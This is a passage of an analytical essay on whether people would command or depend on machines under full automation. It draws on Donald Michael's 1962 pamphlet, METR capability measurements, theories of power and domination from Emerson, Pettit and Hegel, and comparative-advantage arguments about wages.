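# Masters or Dependants: People in a World Where Machines Do Every Task Better

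## The question and the argument behind it

Automation is the transfer of tasks from people to machines. Mills, looms and tractors could each do only a few things, so most of the people they displaced, or at least their children, found other work. Electronic computers made it possible to imagine machines that did nearly everything better than people. Would people command such machines, or live at their mercy? In a 1947 lecture, the British mathematician Alan Turing divided the people around a computer into masters and servants. By 1962 the question had a fairly complete, gloomy answer: a few people would command the machines, and everyone else would depend on those few. Taken a step further, the argument implies that the few would also be dependent, on the machines themselves.

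### What "every task" means

The phrase "outperforms humans at every task" combines three claims that are not always true together. The first is that the machine can do the task at least as well as a person. The second is that it costs less than a person would charge, counting electricity, hardware and the wages of whoever checks the result. The third is that the machine is permitted to do the task. Laws, unions, customers and employers can all keep a person in a job that a machine could do. Accountants would not lose their work to a machine that did it perfectly but cost ten times their fee. Even if a machine could write sound verdicts for pennies, it would not replace judges in a country whose constitution reserves judging to people.

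Test scores, which get most of the headlines, measure ability and little else. Even a claim about ability depends on which people the machine beats and how reliably. It might beat the average worker but lose to the best one. It might also beat every unaided person but do worse than a person who uses it, in which case that person still has a job.

From here on, *full automation* means that machines do nearly every task, including physical ones, both better and more cheaply than people. The exceptions are the few tasks whose point is that a person does them, such as running in a marathon or being godparent to a child.

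### The five premises

The argument has five premises.

- **P1.** Machines come to do nearly every task better and more cheaply than people.
- **P2.** Most people can then no longer live by selling their work.
- **P3.** Directing the machines rests with a few.
- **P4.** Everyone else has no power over those few and lives on what the few hand out.
- **P5.** The few rely on machines they can neither check nor do without.

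P1 to P4 imply a few masters and many dependants. A master is roughly someone who can direct a machine, judge its work and stop it. A dependant is someone who needs something that someone else controls and cannot get it elsewhere. P5 implies that everyone is a dependant. This is consistent with P4, because a person can hold power over other people while depending on the machines.

No premise follows from the earlier ones by logic alone. Even if machines could do everything better, people might still find something to sell. Most people might have little paid work but still have plenty of votes or shares. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give P1 to P4 together about 41% and all five about 33%. These numbers are only an illustration, but a chain of individually plausible steps can easily be less likely than not.

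### How Donald Michael got there in 1962

The American social psychologist Donald Michael reached the conclusion about masters and dependants in *Cybernation* (1962) by forecasting about twenty years ahead. He wrote the pamphlet, which is subtitled "The Silent Conquest" and is under fifty pages long, for the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions in Santa Barbara, California. "Cybernation" was his own word for automation and computers together.

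Most of the pamphlet is about machines displacing workers. Michael noted that the US Census Bureau needed fifty statisticians in 1960 for tabulations that had taken 4,100 in 1950, and he expected machines to replace clerks, middle managers and much of the service trade as well. He thought anyone was unlikely to stop this, because a firm that declined to automate would lose to one that did, and the same probably held between nations. For the years of transition, he sorted people into four "leisure classes" by how much free time they would have and on what terms. The last three pages, headed "After the Take-Over", describe the society he expected once the transition was over.

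It includes a "small, almost separate, society of people in rapport with the advanced computers". These specialists would have a relationship with their machines that they could not share with the average person, and they would need to train for it from childhood, as ballerinas do. Others would do demanding work that calls for judgement. The rest, a large part of the nation, would work short hours on public tasks that the government refused to automate because it feared unemployment.

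Michael then turned from this division of labour to a division of power. Most citizens, including college graduates, would not understand the problems of government or of research. A life built around private recreation would tend to make them indifferent to public responsibility. Authority would become centralised, because managing such an economy takes planning on a scale that Americans had never accepted. No one seizes power in his account, and he wrote that indifference and centralisation together would seem to result in a governing elite "and a popular acceptance" of it.

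Michael never quite said that the specialists would be the governing elite. The link between the two comes from an earlier part of the pamphlet, on privileged information. Governments would own the largest machines and the data to feed them, and having the right information at the right time is, in his view, enough to win power and keep it. Publishing everything would not help much, because even if rival parties had the data and the programs, most people could not tell a good program from a bad one. So his version of P3 rests on knowledge and has little to do with who owns the machines, which looks like the obvious question now.

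His version of P2 is also milder than the one above, because his displaced people do have jobs. But those jobs exist only because a government doesn't allow machines to do them, and a later government could. The restriction keeps people busy but gives them little bargaining power. Such a job is close to an allowance, since someone else chooses to pay for it and can stop.

The pamphlet also contains the materials for P5. Michael quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener on programs that learned to play checkers and, after ten to twenty hours of practice, beat the people who had programmed them. Wiener worried that the operator of such a machine loses sight of how it reaches its conclusions, and so may lack the information to step in before something goes wrong. Michael also thought the machines would be hard to give up, because the harm would show up late. Firms that automate usually just don't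 hire, and people who were never hired are hard to count. By the time anyone noticed, the equipment would be running and going back would cost too much. He did not conclude that the elite would become dependants themselves, but his last sentence comes close. Having said that a cybernated society would need a "logic" of its own, he warned of a world "run by (and for?) ever more intelligent, ever more versatile slaves".

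### The forecasts that failed

Three years later, Time's cover story of 2 April 1965, *The Cybernated Generation*, repeated Michael's lines about the separate society and the ballerinas. It also reported that "some of the more radical prophets" foresaw a time when as little as 2% of the workforce would have jobs, but it named none of them and gave no date. The IBM economist Joseph Froomkin, a more moderate forecaster, expected a 20-hour week, perhaps within a century. Time also cited a government estimate that automation was causing some 35,000 American workers a week to lose or change their jobs, yet total unemployment had hardly moved.

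Michael expected that within twenty years, by 1982, machines outside the laboratory would do original thinking about as well as most middle-level staff. He was wrong by something like four decades, and in 1982 offices were still full of typists and filing clerks. In *Cybernation*, a review of the pamphlet in Dissent, the reviewer went further and wrote that the real question would "very soon" be whether industrial workers had any hours of work at all. Time's *This 50-Year-Old Prediction About Computers Will Make You Sad* (2015) apologised to readers who had hoped computers would do everything tiresome.

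The sociologist Daniel Bell anticipated much of this in "The Bogey of Automation", published in The New York Review of Books in August 1965. He argued for looking at automation's effect on the whole economy instead of at striking examples. Output per hour of work had grown by about 2% a year from 1909 to 1947 and by about 3% since the war. In manufacturing, where robots were supposedly at work, the post-war figure was only 2.5%. The federal government had adopted computers faster than any other part of the economy, yet a survey of 1,325,000 of its employees found that computers had displaced 1,628 of them in three years, and that at most 2% of those displaced had lost their jobs. Bell dismissed the idea of a factory economy run by a handful of people as science fiction, and argued that unemployment was high because the economy had grown too slowly to absorb new workers and rising productivity.

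Michael answered in The New York Review of Books that November. He pointed out that he had written that cybernation would "disrupt" the labour market, and had chosen the word to include people who kept their jobs but saw the content and standing of those jobs change. He said no serious student of the matter expected full automation soon. He also argued that averages hide early effects, borrowing the Secretary of Labor's joke that a man with one foot on a hot stove and the other in a deep freezer is, on average, comfortable.

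Bell was right about his own period, but it is less clear how much that counts against the five premises, because P1 was not close to true in 1965. The RAND mathematician Richard Bellman told Time that if a one-year-old child could do a thing, a computer could not. When a machine like that takes someone's job, a vast number of tasks remain that only people can do. This is largely why centuries of displacement had not stopped the workforce from growing, as the Marxist writer Paul Mattick (1962) observed in discussing Michael. The record shows what happens to workers while P1 is false. It would be a guide to what happens when P1 is true only if there were still something comparable for displaced workers to turn to, which P2 disputes.

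The record does give reason to doubt predictions about timing. Intelligent people looked at 22,500 computers and a robot arm that oiled clocks and concluded that something different in kind had arrived. They underestimated the distance between an impressive machine and a general one. Anyone who now says that P1 is a year or two away is making the same kind of claim and needs better evidence than they had.

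### What machines can do at the end of 2026

Better evidence comes from the best-known measure of AI capability, produced by METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Ajeya Cotra, 2026) explains that the difficulty of a task is the time a human expert would need for it, and a model's 50% "time horizon" is the length of task at which it succeeds about half the time. Claude Opus 4.5, from the AI company Anthropic, had a horizon of about five hours on software tasks. Opus 4.6, which followed ten weeks later, had one of about twelve hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the twelve-hour figure literally. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contains few very long tasks and the human times for those are often guesses.

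Statisticians have since checked the measure. William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed it for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks of between two and thirty minutes are all about equally hard for a machine. A rise from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than one from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is still more reliable than any single horizon estimate, but the people METR timed on the harder tasks may have been more skilled than those it timed on the easier ones. This possible bias remains untested and could also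 change the doubling time.

Half the time is also a strange standard for work. Few employers would keep a bookkeeper who got every second ledger wrong. METR's method assumes that the chance of success falls with the length of the task along a curve of roughly this form:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β measures how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% gives t = h × 4^(−1/β). The 80% horizon is therefore a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and a tenth of it if β is 0.6. If a job has ten steps and each independently succeeds 80% of the time, the whole job succeeds about one time in nine when nobody checks the work along the way.

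On real work, the length of task that agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps) can handle seems to fall steeply when they must succeed more often. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers the company's own researchers, agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October 2026, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, they rose from 13% to 35%. But in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used the same company's data to estimate how long a task can be if agents are to succeed 80% of the time. His estimate was about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and about nine for Google. The OpenAI figure is roughly a tenth of the length of task that the company's agents finish almost half the time.

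Naam's larger complaint is that these lengths are 33 and 41 times shorter than those forecasters infer from general capability scores. Some of that gap arises because METR times a generally skilled programmer, while an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as quick, so the same work counts as a shorter task inside a laboratory. That still leaves a factor of three or four unexplained. Naam is a critic arguing a case, and the adjustments are his own, but METR accepts his basic point that messy work is harder than tidy tests.

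How well the machines do depends as much on the kind of work as on its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that work which looks finished can still need substantial correction by a person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found the same unevenness when they updated METR's measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new tests include longer and more open-ended tasks, one of which was to design an evaluation that METR could use. METR's staff judged none of the machines' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*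 (2026). Training by trial and error works best where a computer can check the answer at once, as in code and mathematics, while it can take years to find out that a research direction is a good one.

There is much less evidence on cost. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth of users used at least $23,000 worth a day, which is more than a typical American worker earns in three months. List prices overstate what OpenAI pays, and the figures don't measure how much work the money bought. The researchers evidently think it bought a lot. When asked what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median researcher said 40% of their team's headcount. But a machine can be better without being cheaper, and P1 requires both.

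All of this work is done at a computer, and none of the numbers above come from robots, but P1 also covers roofing, nursing and picking fruit. Bellman's other example, telling a man's face from a woman's, has long been easy for computers, so his rule about one-year-olds no longer holds for vision. Still, progress in software is weak evidence about progress in physical work. Current training methods are worst at learning from feedback that is slow and harmful to obtain, such as a dropped patient or a leaking roof. On the other side, Michael's point still holds that nobody would be likely to build an automatic bricklayer, because it would be easier to redesign houses to need no bricklaying. Machines may take over physical work without matching human dexterity, provided that people rebuild the surroundings to suit them, which takes time and money.

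### When full automation might arrive

Forecasts moved sharply in November 2026, mostly because of one report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was already speeding up AI development. Its main finding, according to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though human researchers remained in control. In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model estimated that they were about twelve times as productive. The gap between that estimate and the near doubling of the company's pace suggests that people overestimate how much AI helps them or that other things slow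 the work.

Outsiders cannot determine which, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Michael's worry about privileged information has held up better than the dates he gave. Naam also mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs account for much of the speed-up.

At the fast end of the forecasts, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, who now expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate, in 2027. The article also quotes Cotra, who says more cautiously that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. The magazine notes that such forecasters form a small circle, most of whom still expect a timeline of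 a few years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance that a superintelligence fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under one half. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, unless people slow things down. OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. Naam thinks the charts behind the early dates are wrong about real work, and that the gap between the two is widening.

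These milestones all fall short of full automation. The most ambitious one that thezvi discusses is a system that can do every *digital* task, and the others concern AI research alone. A fast enough explosion might bring full automation soon afterwards, if the resulting systems could design good robots and people let them build the factories. But someone could accept 2028 for every digital task and still expect full automation to come decades later, because they think robots will be slow to build or stay more expensive than people, or that voters will keep the jobs for themselves.

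## What makes someone a master or a dependant

### The four parts of mastery

P3 and P5 both depend on what mastery is. Full mastery has four parts: the right to direct a machine, the machine's obedience, the ability to judge its work, and the power to stop or replace it.

People can lose any one of these and keep the rest. A systems administrator who has just been fired may find that her password still works. The machines obey her, she understands them better than anyone still at the company, and she can switch them off, but she no longer has the right to control them. A farmer whose self-driving tractor ploughs the wrong field has the right to control it, sees the mistake and can turn off the engine, but the tractor doesn't obey him. A shopkeeper who uses software to prepare her tax return can get it to do as she asks and could hire an accountant instead, but she can't judge whether the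 final figure is correct.

People can lose the power to stop or replace a machine even while they understand it and it follows their orders. A city council may have engineers who understand every line of the program that runs its drainage pumps, and the pumps may follow every order. But if the city lies below sea level and has no other pumps, the council can't stop them for long without flooding the city.

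A right to direct a machine is mostly a claim on other people, who have to respect it and help enforce it. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the American sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) gave the example of a dean who can make a professor hand in his grades on time but can't make him polish the dean's car. The other professors back the demand for grades but would side with their colleague about the car. If neighbours, police and courts stop backing an owner's claim to a machine, the owner can direct it only as far as it still obeys.

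Someone who can't judge a machine's work usually can't tell whether the machine is obeying, except in crude cases like the tractor. The shopkeeper told her software to follow the tax code, so she assumes it did. This makes losing judgement more dangerous than it looks. But she can pay someone to check the work, so whether anyone at all can judge it often matters more than whether she can.

### Dependence and power

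Emerson's main complaint was about statements like "X is powerful", which leave out whom X has power over. He treated power as a property of a relation between two parties, since the same person commonly dominates one neighbour and defers to another. His theory has two definitions. A's dependence on B rises with how much A wants the things that B can grant or withhold, and falls with how easily A can get them elsewhere, counting the cost of doing so. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, even if A never tries. Emerson then claimed that one party's power equals the other's dependence:

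P(A over B) = D(B on A)

P(B over A) = D(A on B)

The stronger party's power advantage is its power over the weaker party minus the weaker party's power over it. If the two amounts are equal and large, neither party has an advantage, but each still has a great deal of power over the other.

Suppose a bookkeeper earns $50,000 a year at a small firm. Emerson left the exact formula for dependence to experiment, but a crude measure is what each side would lose in the first year if they parted. The firm would lose $12,000 on finding a replacement and correcting the newcomer's mistakes. The bookkeeper would lose about $6,000, because she would be out of work for a month and then take a job at $48,000. The firm depends on her more than she depends on it, so she can probably get Fridays off.

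Then software becomes available that keeps the books better than she does for $3,000 a year. She might find work as a dental receptionist after three months, at $40,000, if the software can only do bookkeeping. But if machines do nearly everything better and more cheaply, no other employer will want to hire her either.

| | Firm would lose | She would lose | Power advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | $12,000 | $6,000 | Hers, by $6,000 |
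| Software does bookkeeping only | Nothing | $20,000 | The firm's, by $20,000 |
| Full automation | Nothing | $50,000 | The firm's, by $50,000 |

In this example, the firm still wants correct accounts and she still wants an income, both as much as before. Only their alternatives have changed, and the firm's owner need not have planned it. Emerson described two children who take turns because they have only each other to play with. When a third child moves in and befriends one of them, the one with the new friend starts getting her way more often. Emerson expected this to happen even if none of the children understood why. Full automation similarly gives every employer a new alternative and gives workers none.

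The firm now depends on whoever sells the software. This hardly matters if several companies sell it, but a single seller can raise the price until the firm would rather have a bookkeeper again. Being able to rehire the woman it no longer needs therefore protects the firm from its supplier, but only for as long as people still know how to keep books.

Emerson thought that unequal relations are unstable, and identified four ways for the weaker party to restore the balance. It can want less, find another source, join forces with others, or give the stronger party a reason to care about the relation, usually by offering prestige. Wanting less helps little when people depend on the stronger party for food. Emerson noted that Marx called on workers to join forces, but a strike works because employers lose something when work stops. A firm that doesn't need its bookkeepers loses nothing even if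 a thousand of them leave together, so unneeded workers would need some other leverage, such as votes. Another source of income would also help, and an owner who has everything else might still value prestige.

Emerson's actors are people and groups, so his equations don't transfer directly to machines. A town may depend completely on a dam, but the dam has no power over the town in any useful sense, because it makes no demands. Dependence on a machine gives someone power only if a person controls the machine or the machine itself wants something.

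### The kindly master

Suppose the owner keeps the bookkeeper on at full pay because he likes her. Nothing bad happens to her, but she may hesitate to put up a poster for the party he detests. Philosophers in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party, would say that he dominates her. Philip Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, defines domination as having the power to interfere more or less at will in someone's choices, whether or not one uses it. Interference includes removing an option, penalizing it, lying about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these.

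Pettit's own example is an employer who could fire an employee for speaking out about the government but chooses not to at election time. The employee can speak, but only with the employer's permission. Roman writers took the same view of a slave with an easy-going master. Pettit told the magazine Persuasion that American colonists complained of something similar in the 1760s, when the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act but declared at the same time that it could impose such taxes whenever it wished. On the rival view, people are free as long as nobody actually interferes with them, so the bookkeeper has no complaint.

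Dependence can exist without domination. A diabetic needs insulin that other people make, but if the law obliges pharmacies to supply it, no pharmacist can control her vote by threatening to withhold it. The reverse is also possible, since a mugger may briefly dominate someone who needs nothing from him. This matters for P4 because people could need the machines' output without being dominated by the machines' owners. For that, they would need protection against anyone's power to cut them off at will, but they would not have to be self-sufficient.

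By Pettit's standard, people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason to feel fear or show deference because of another's power. The standard covers basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and managing one's own affairs, and it doesn't require complete protection from other people's power. Small penalties don't matter much, and the prospect of disgrace may restrain a rich man as well as a law would.

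The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that domination is everywhere on this definition, since any group of neighbours could band together and overpower a person, and so they already dominate him. Pettit replies that a group that might form is different from an agent that exists and has the power now, and that an agent has no power to interfere if it doesn't know that it could. Hostile customers in a café dominate a newcomer only if each of them knows that the others would back him up. Pettit's first point is also useful for machines. A company that could shut down a country's power stations this afternoon dominates that country, however good its intentions, while one that might someday build machines able to do so does not dominate it yet, though the country has reason to worry in proportion to how likely that is.

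Kolodny thinks the real evil is inferiority to another person, which requires that the people involved notice and respond to the difference in power. He calls it "a kind of category mistake" to rank an individual below a collective body. The disagreement has an odd consequence for P5. If machines held all the power, and no person had more than any other, nobody would be anyone's inferior in Kolodny's sense. Pettit's complaint could still apply if a machine counts as an agent. Pettit defines an agent as a system that reliably achieves a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of them. He has people and organisations in mind, but his definition doesn't exclude software. It is harder to say whether a machine could know its own power in the way he requires.

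### Five hard cases

An airline passenger depends on the pilots for her life, can't judge their flying and can't get off mid-flight. Hardly anyone finds this degrading. She chose the flight, it lasts a few hours, and the pilots want to land safely as much as she does. Kolodny thinks an inequality of power is less objectionable, or not objectionable at all, when it is brief, confined to one setting or easy to escape, and the pilots' power over her meets most of these conditions. Inspectors and other pilots can also judge the crew for her. Her position would be much more like the one in P5 if everyone had to board, the flight never landed and nobody could examine the pilots.

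A retired postman on a state pension needs money that someone else controls, and does nothing in return that the payer needs. Emerson's equations suggest that he should be nearly powerless. But a clerk who dislikes him can't stop the pension, because the law fixes the amount and the postman can go to court. The legislature could cut everyone's pension, and is restrained largely by pensioners voting together. The postman is a dependant, but the clerk doesn't dominate him, and whether the legislature dominates him depends on how well he and other voters can control it. An allowance might come with similar protection or with none.

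A six-year-old king with a regent has only the right to command. His ministers obey the regent, and he can't tell good advice from bad or dismiss anyone. Since Pettit requires a dominator to know of his power, the boy probably doesn't dominate his subjects, while the regent may well dominate both them and him. Regencies end because children grow up, but if machines governed in people's name, people might keep every right they have now and never become able to take over.

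A shareholder who couldn't say what her company makes also has rights without understanding, but her position is far better than the boy's. Directors owe her a legal duty, auditors check the accounts, and she can sell her shares the same day. She is neither a master nor a dependant, because she has one vote among millions and such good alternatives that she barely depends on the firm. Her security rests on other people's judgement, because the share price is informative only if some investors understand the business. If none did, she could still sell, but she would be swapping one company she didn't understand for another without a reliable price to guide her.

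A well-kept dog depends on its owner for food, medical care and a warm bed. The law forbids cruelty, but the owner decides where the dog lives, whether it breeds and, often, when it dies. On Emerson's account, the dog has some power over its owner for as long as the owner loves it and wouldn't accept another dog in its place. Pettit's theory concerns persons, but it implies that people in the dog's position would be unfree, however kindly they were treated and even if they never noticed their situation. On Kolodny's account, people who never noticed would not be subordinate to anyone. Pettit seems to have the better answer, since it would be strange if people could escape the problem by being too contented to see it.

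### Hegel's lord and bondsman

A much older argument is that mastery defeats itself. The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel made it in *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807), in a few famously difficult pages on "Lordship and Bondage". English readers usually know the passage as the master–slave dialectic, but Hegel's word *Knecht* means a servant, as *The roots of Hegel's "master-slave relationship"* (2007) notes.

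The story begins when two self-aware beings meet. Each is sure of its own independence but needs the other to recognise it, because being sure doesn't prove it. They fight to the death to show that they value freedom above survival. If one dies, the survivor goes without recognition, because the dead can't give it. If one gives in for fear of dying, the winner becomes the lord and the loser his bondsman.

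The lord now deals with the world through the bondsman, who might grow and cook the food while the lord only eats it. But the recognition that the lord receives is "one-sided and unequal", because it comes from someone whom he doesn't recognise in return. He wanted proof of his independence, but that proof depends on someone who is himself dependent.

The bondsman develops in the opposite direction. His terror of death has unsettled everything he took for granted, and service teaches him to restrain his desires. The things he makes outlast what the lord consumes. He sees his own activity in them, and so discovers that he has a "mind of his own". Hegel thought this discovery required both the fear and the work.

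If a machine takes the bondsman's place, the only part of this that still applies is the lord's reliance on work he no longer does himself. The machine has not surrendered out of fear, and few owners would care whether it recognised them. Natalia Juchniewicz (2024) tries to extend the theory of recognition to technology, but even in her model the recognition goes only one way. The dependants of P4 have no place in Hegel's story. They neither command nor work, so they can't win independence as the bondsman does.

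The lord may also be better off than Hegel supposed. Joe Saunders (2025), in *What's Wrong with the Master?*, points out that a master depends on a servant in the trivial sense that nobody can dominate without someone to dominate, just as a man who kicks Saunders's bicycle whenever he passes depends on Saunders. Relying on the servant's labour is more substantial, but the master might be able to do the work and simply prefer not to, in which case he could manage if the servant left. Emerson's point about alternatives applies here too.

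Poor recognition is a problem only for a master who wants recognition. Saunders cites the psychiatrist Frantz Fanon, who wrote that the colonial master wanted work from the slave, not recognition. Most owners of machines are presumably like that. The philosopher Allen Wood has argued that a master who does want recognition can get it from other masters. The owners of the machines could likewise admire one another, which also weakens the dependants' hope of gaining power by offering them prestige.

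Saunders himself thinks mastery over people is wrong because it dominates them, whether or not it satisfies the master. He allows that masters miss something, such as healthy relationships with those beneath them, but they may not mind. If he is right, a society of few masters and many dependants would not collapse simply because the masters found it empty.

### The tragedy of the master

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna, applied Hegel's passage to automation in *The tragedy of the master* (2015). He was responding to warnings that robots would enslave people. He argued that the main problem is "that we remain masters", and that automation threatens to make us vulnerable, alienated and automated masters.

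The masters are vulnerable because they rely heavily on the technology, and alienated because the machine stands between them and the world it acts on. Coeckelbergh grants that alienation is a matter of degree. A surgeon who operates on a distant patient through a robot still performs much of the task, while someone who delegates the whole task performs none of it. He argues that masters who supervise machines to keep them running are not working in the relevant sense, which is mixing one's labour with nature. Repairing a machine does count as work, and it involves practical know-how. Someone who mends pumps learns what a failing bearing sounds like, and is therefore better placed to judge the work than someone who has learned only what a control panel shows.

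The most speculative idea is that the masters themselves become automated. This seems to mean that people who live among automatic systems start to act like them, much as a call-centre worker with a script ends up speaking like a recording.

How tragic this is depends partly on what the masters want, as it did with Hegel's lord. A man who wants clean shirts and doesn't miss washing them has lost little through alienation. Vulnerability is more serious, because he suffers if the machine fails, whether or not he minded relying on it. This is the part of Coeckelbergh's argument that supports P5, and it doesn't depend on Hegel's theory of recognition.

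Coeckelbergh later questioned his own argument, objecting to the talk of slavery and to what it assumes about how people relate to technology. *Beyond the Command*, a 2021 paper on the design of social machines, gives one reason to be uneasy about such talk. It argues that humanlike robots designed for total subservience carry over the social relations of slavery and colonialism and make them look legitimate. This worry concerns how people would come to treat one another, and it applies much better to a robot butler than to a drainage pump.

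The word "we" is also a problem because it treats people as one group. If P3 is true, only a few people remain masters, and contrasting humanity with machines hides the difference between the bookkeeper and the man who no longer needs her. Coeckelbergh acknowledges this, and thinks the debate about masters and slaves is useful partly because it draws attention to relations between humans, particularly power and unemployment.

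Those relations need not rank people in a single order. The firm's owner can dismiss the bookkeeper whenever he likes, so he dominates her. He can't check his software's work, so he is only partly its master, and if only one company sells it, he depends on that company. That company's chief executive may understand the software perfectly and still need a licence from a government that the bookkeeper helps to elect. Each of them is a master in some respects and a dependant in others. The question of whether people would command the machines or live at their mercy therefore needs a separate answer for each group of people and for each of the four things that a master has.

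## Whether people could still earn a living

The bookkeeper could not find other work under full automation, because machines did every other job better and more cheaply too. Many economists would object that people who are worse than machines at everything might still find work. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs one, because she can't bill for legal work during the hours she spends typing. If the same reasoning applies to people and machines, P2 could be false even if P1 is true.

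### Comparative advantage and the price of a machine

The objection relies on comparative advantage, which the English economist David Ricardo used in 1817 to explain why countries trade. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if she gives up less of other things to do it than anyone else would. She can have one even if she is worse than everyone else at every task.

Suppose a machine can do 100 repairs or tend 10 gardens in an hour, and a person can do 5 repairs or tend 2 gardens. The machine gives up 10 repairs for each garden it tends, while the person gives up only 2.5, so fewer repairs are lost when she does the gardening, even though the machine is five times as fast at it. An hour of her gardening frees the machine for twelve minutes, in which it does 20 repairs. Those repairs are worth something to somebody, so there is always something to pay her with.

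How much is another matter. If she does repairs, nobody will pay more for an hour of her work than a machine would charge for the same 5 repairs, which take it three minutes. Her pay therefore can't exceed 5% of the machine's hourly hire price. That is $20 if the machine costs $400 an hour and 20 cents if it costs $4. In general:

w ≤ (h/m) × r

Here w is her hourly pay, h and m are how much work she and the machine do in an hour, and r is the hire price. Switching to gardening raises the most she can earn to 20% of the hire price, which is $80 if r is $400 and 80 cents if r is $4. She can use comparative advantage to choose a job, but it sets no minimum for r. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that no economic law ensures that there is a job for everyone who wants one, or that the jobs pay above any threshold.

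The example leaves out that machines may stay scarce. If they all have more valuable uses than repairs, the price of hiring one stays high, and so does the ceiling on her pay. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* disputes the forecast that people will become obsolete like horses, largely by arguing that computing power will always have better uses. But under P1, machines are cheaper than people as well as better. If a machine costs $400 an hour, a repair by machine costs $4, and a person content with $15 an hour could do it for $3, so P1 is false for repairs. People who expect scarcity to protect wages are therefore doubting P1 more than P2.

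The example also leaves out that goods get cheaper. When the hire price falls from $400 to $4, competition should bring the price of a repair down from $4 to 4 cents. Both before and after, an hour's pay buys 5 repairs, the number she could do herself in that hour. If everything she needed were like repairs, cheap machines could never leave her with less than she could produce for herself.

Unfortunately, she also needs somewhere to live. A room at $600 a month takes 30 hours of work at $20 an hour and 3,000 hours at 20 cents, and a month has about 730 hours. Land doesn't become plentiful because machines do, and its price may rise if their owners want it for data centres and solar panels. The price of a necessity that depends on something scarce can therefore fall much more slowly than wages. Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, warns of the outcome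 in his title. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any task a person can, though some economists restrict it to mental work.)

The rate of 5 repairs an hour is not fixed either, since a repairer without tools does fewer. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, another forum post, sketches a model in which investors divide their money between tools for people and machines that work alone. If capital normally earns a third of income, wages hold steady only when the technology that people work with improves at least a third as fast as the machines do. If machines improve by 10% a year, people's technology must improve by 3.3% a year, and the post raises the concern that it might improve by only 1–2%. A commenter adds that surroundings matter too. Roads built for cars have nowhere to tie up a horse, and someone whose colleagues are nearly all machines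 may become slower at her job without losing any ability.

### Restrepo's limit on wages

Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, extended the ceiling on the repairer's pay to a whole economy. Restrepo is an economist at Yale who also sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council. He assumes that some finite amount of computing can replace any kind of human work, physical work included, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. Markets are competitive, and computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. The amount of any kind of work that gets done is

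X = L + Q/α

where L is the work that people do, Q is the computing that goes into the task, and α is the computing it takes to replace one unit of human work.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. The economy can grow indefinitely without more supplementary work. His examples of this second kind include hospitality, the arts, judging and perhaps academic economics. He proves that machines eventually enter all bottleneck work. If people kept deliveries to themselves, for example, everything else would multiply while deliveries stayed the same, until some computing would be worth more in deliveries than in any other use.

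This seems to contradict Ricardo's model, in which each country specialises in what it does relatively well. Restrepo replies that the two countries do not always both specialise fully. When one is much larger than the other, it makes both goods and determines their prices, and in this comparison the machines correspond to the larger country.

People can still work and earn, but the most they can earn per unit of work is

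W = A × C

where C is the computing needed to replace a person in whichever of her tasks is hardest to replace, and A is what one more unit of computing adds to output. The ceiling also covers supplementary work that no machine does. If waiters' pay rose above it, restaurants would switch to machines. They don't switch because so many people are willing to wait tables that pay stays too low to make it worthwhile.

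Output grows with computing but wages don't, so the labour share (the part of the economy's income that goes to workers) falls towards zero. If human work is measured by the computing power needed to replace it, the labour share can't exceed human work's fraction of all computing power, human and machine combined. Restrepo estimates that the world's computers perform about 10^21 operations per second and could eventually perform 10^54, while a human brain performs between 10^15 and 10^18.

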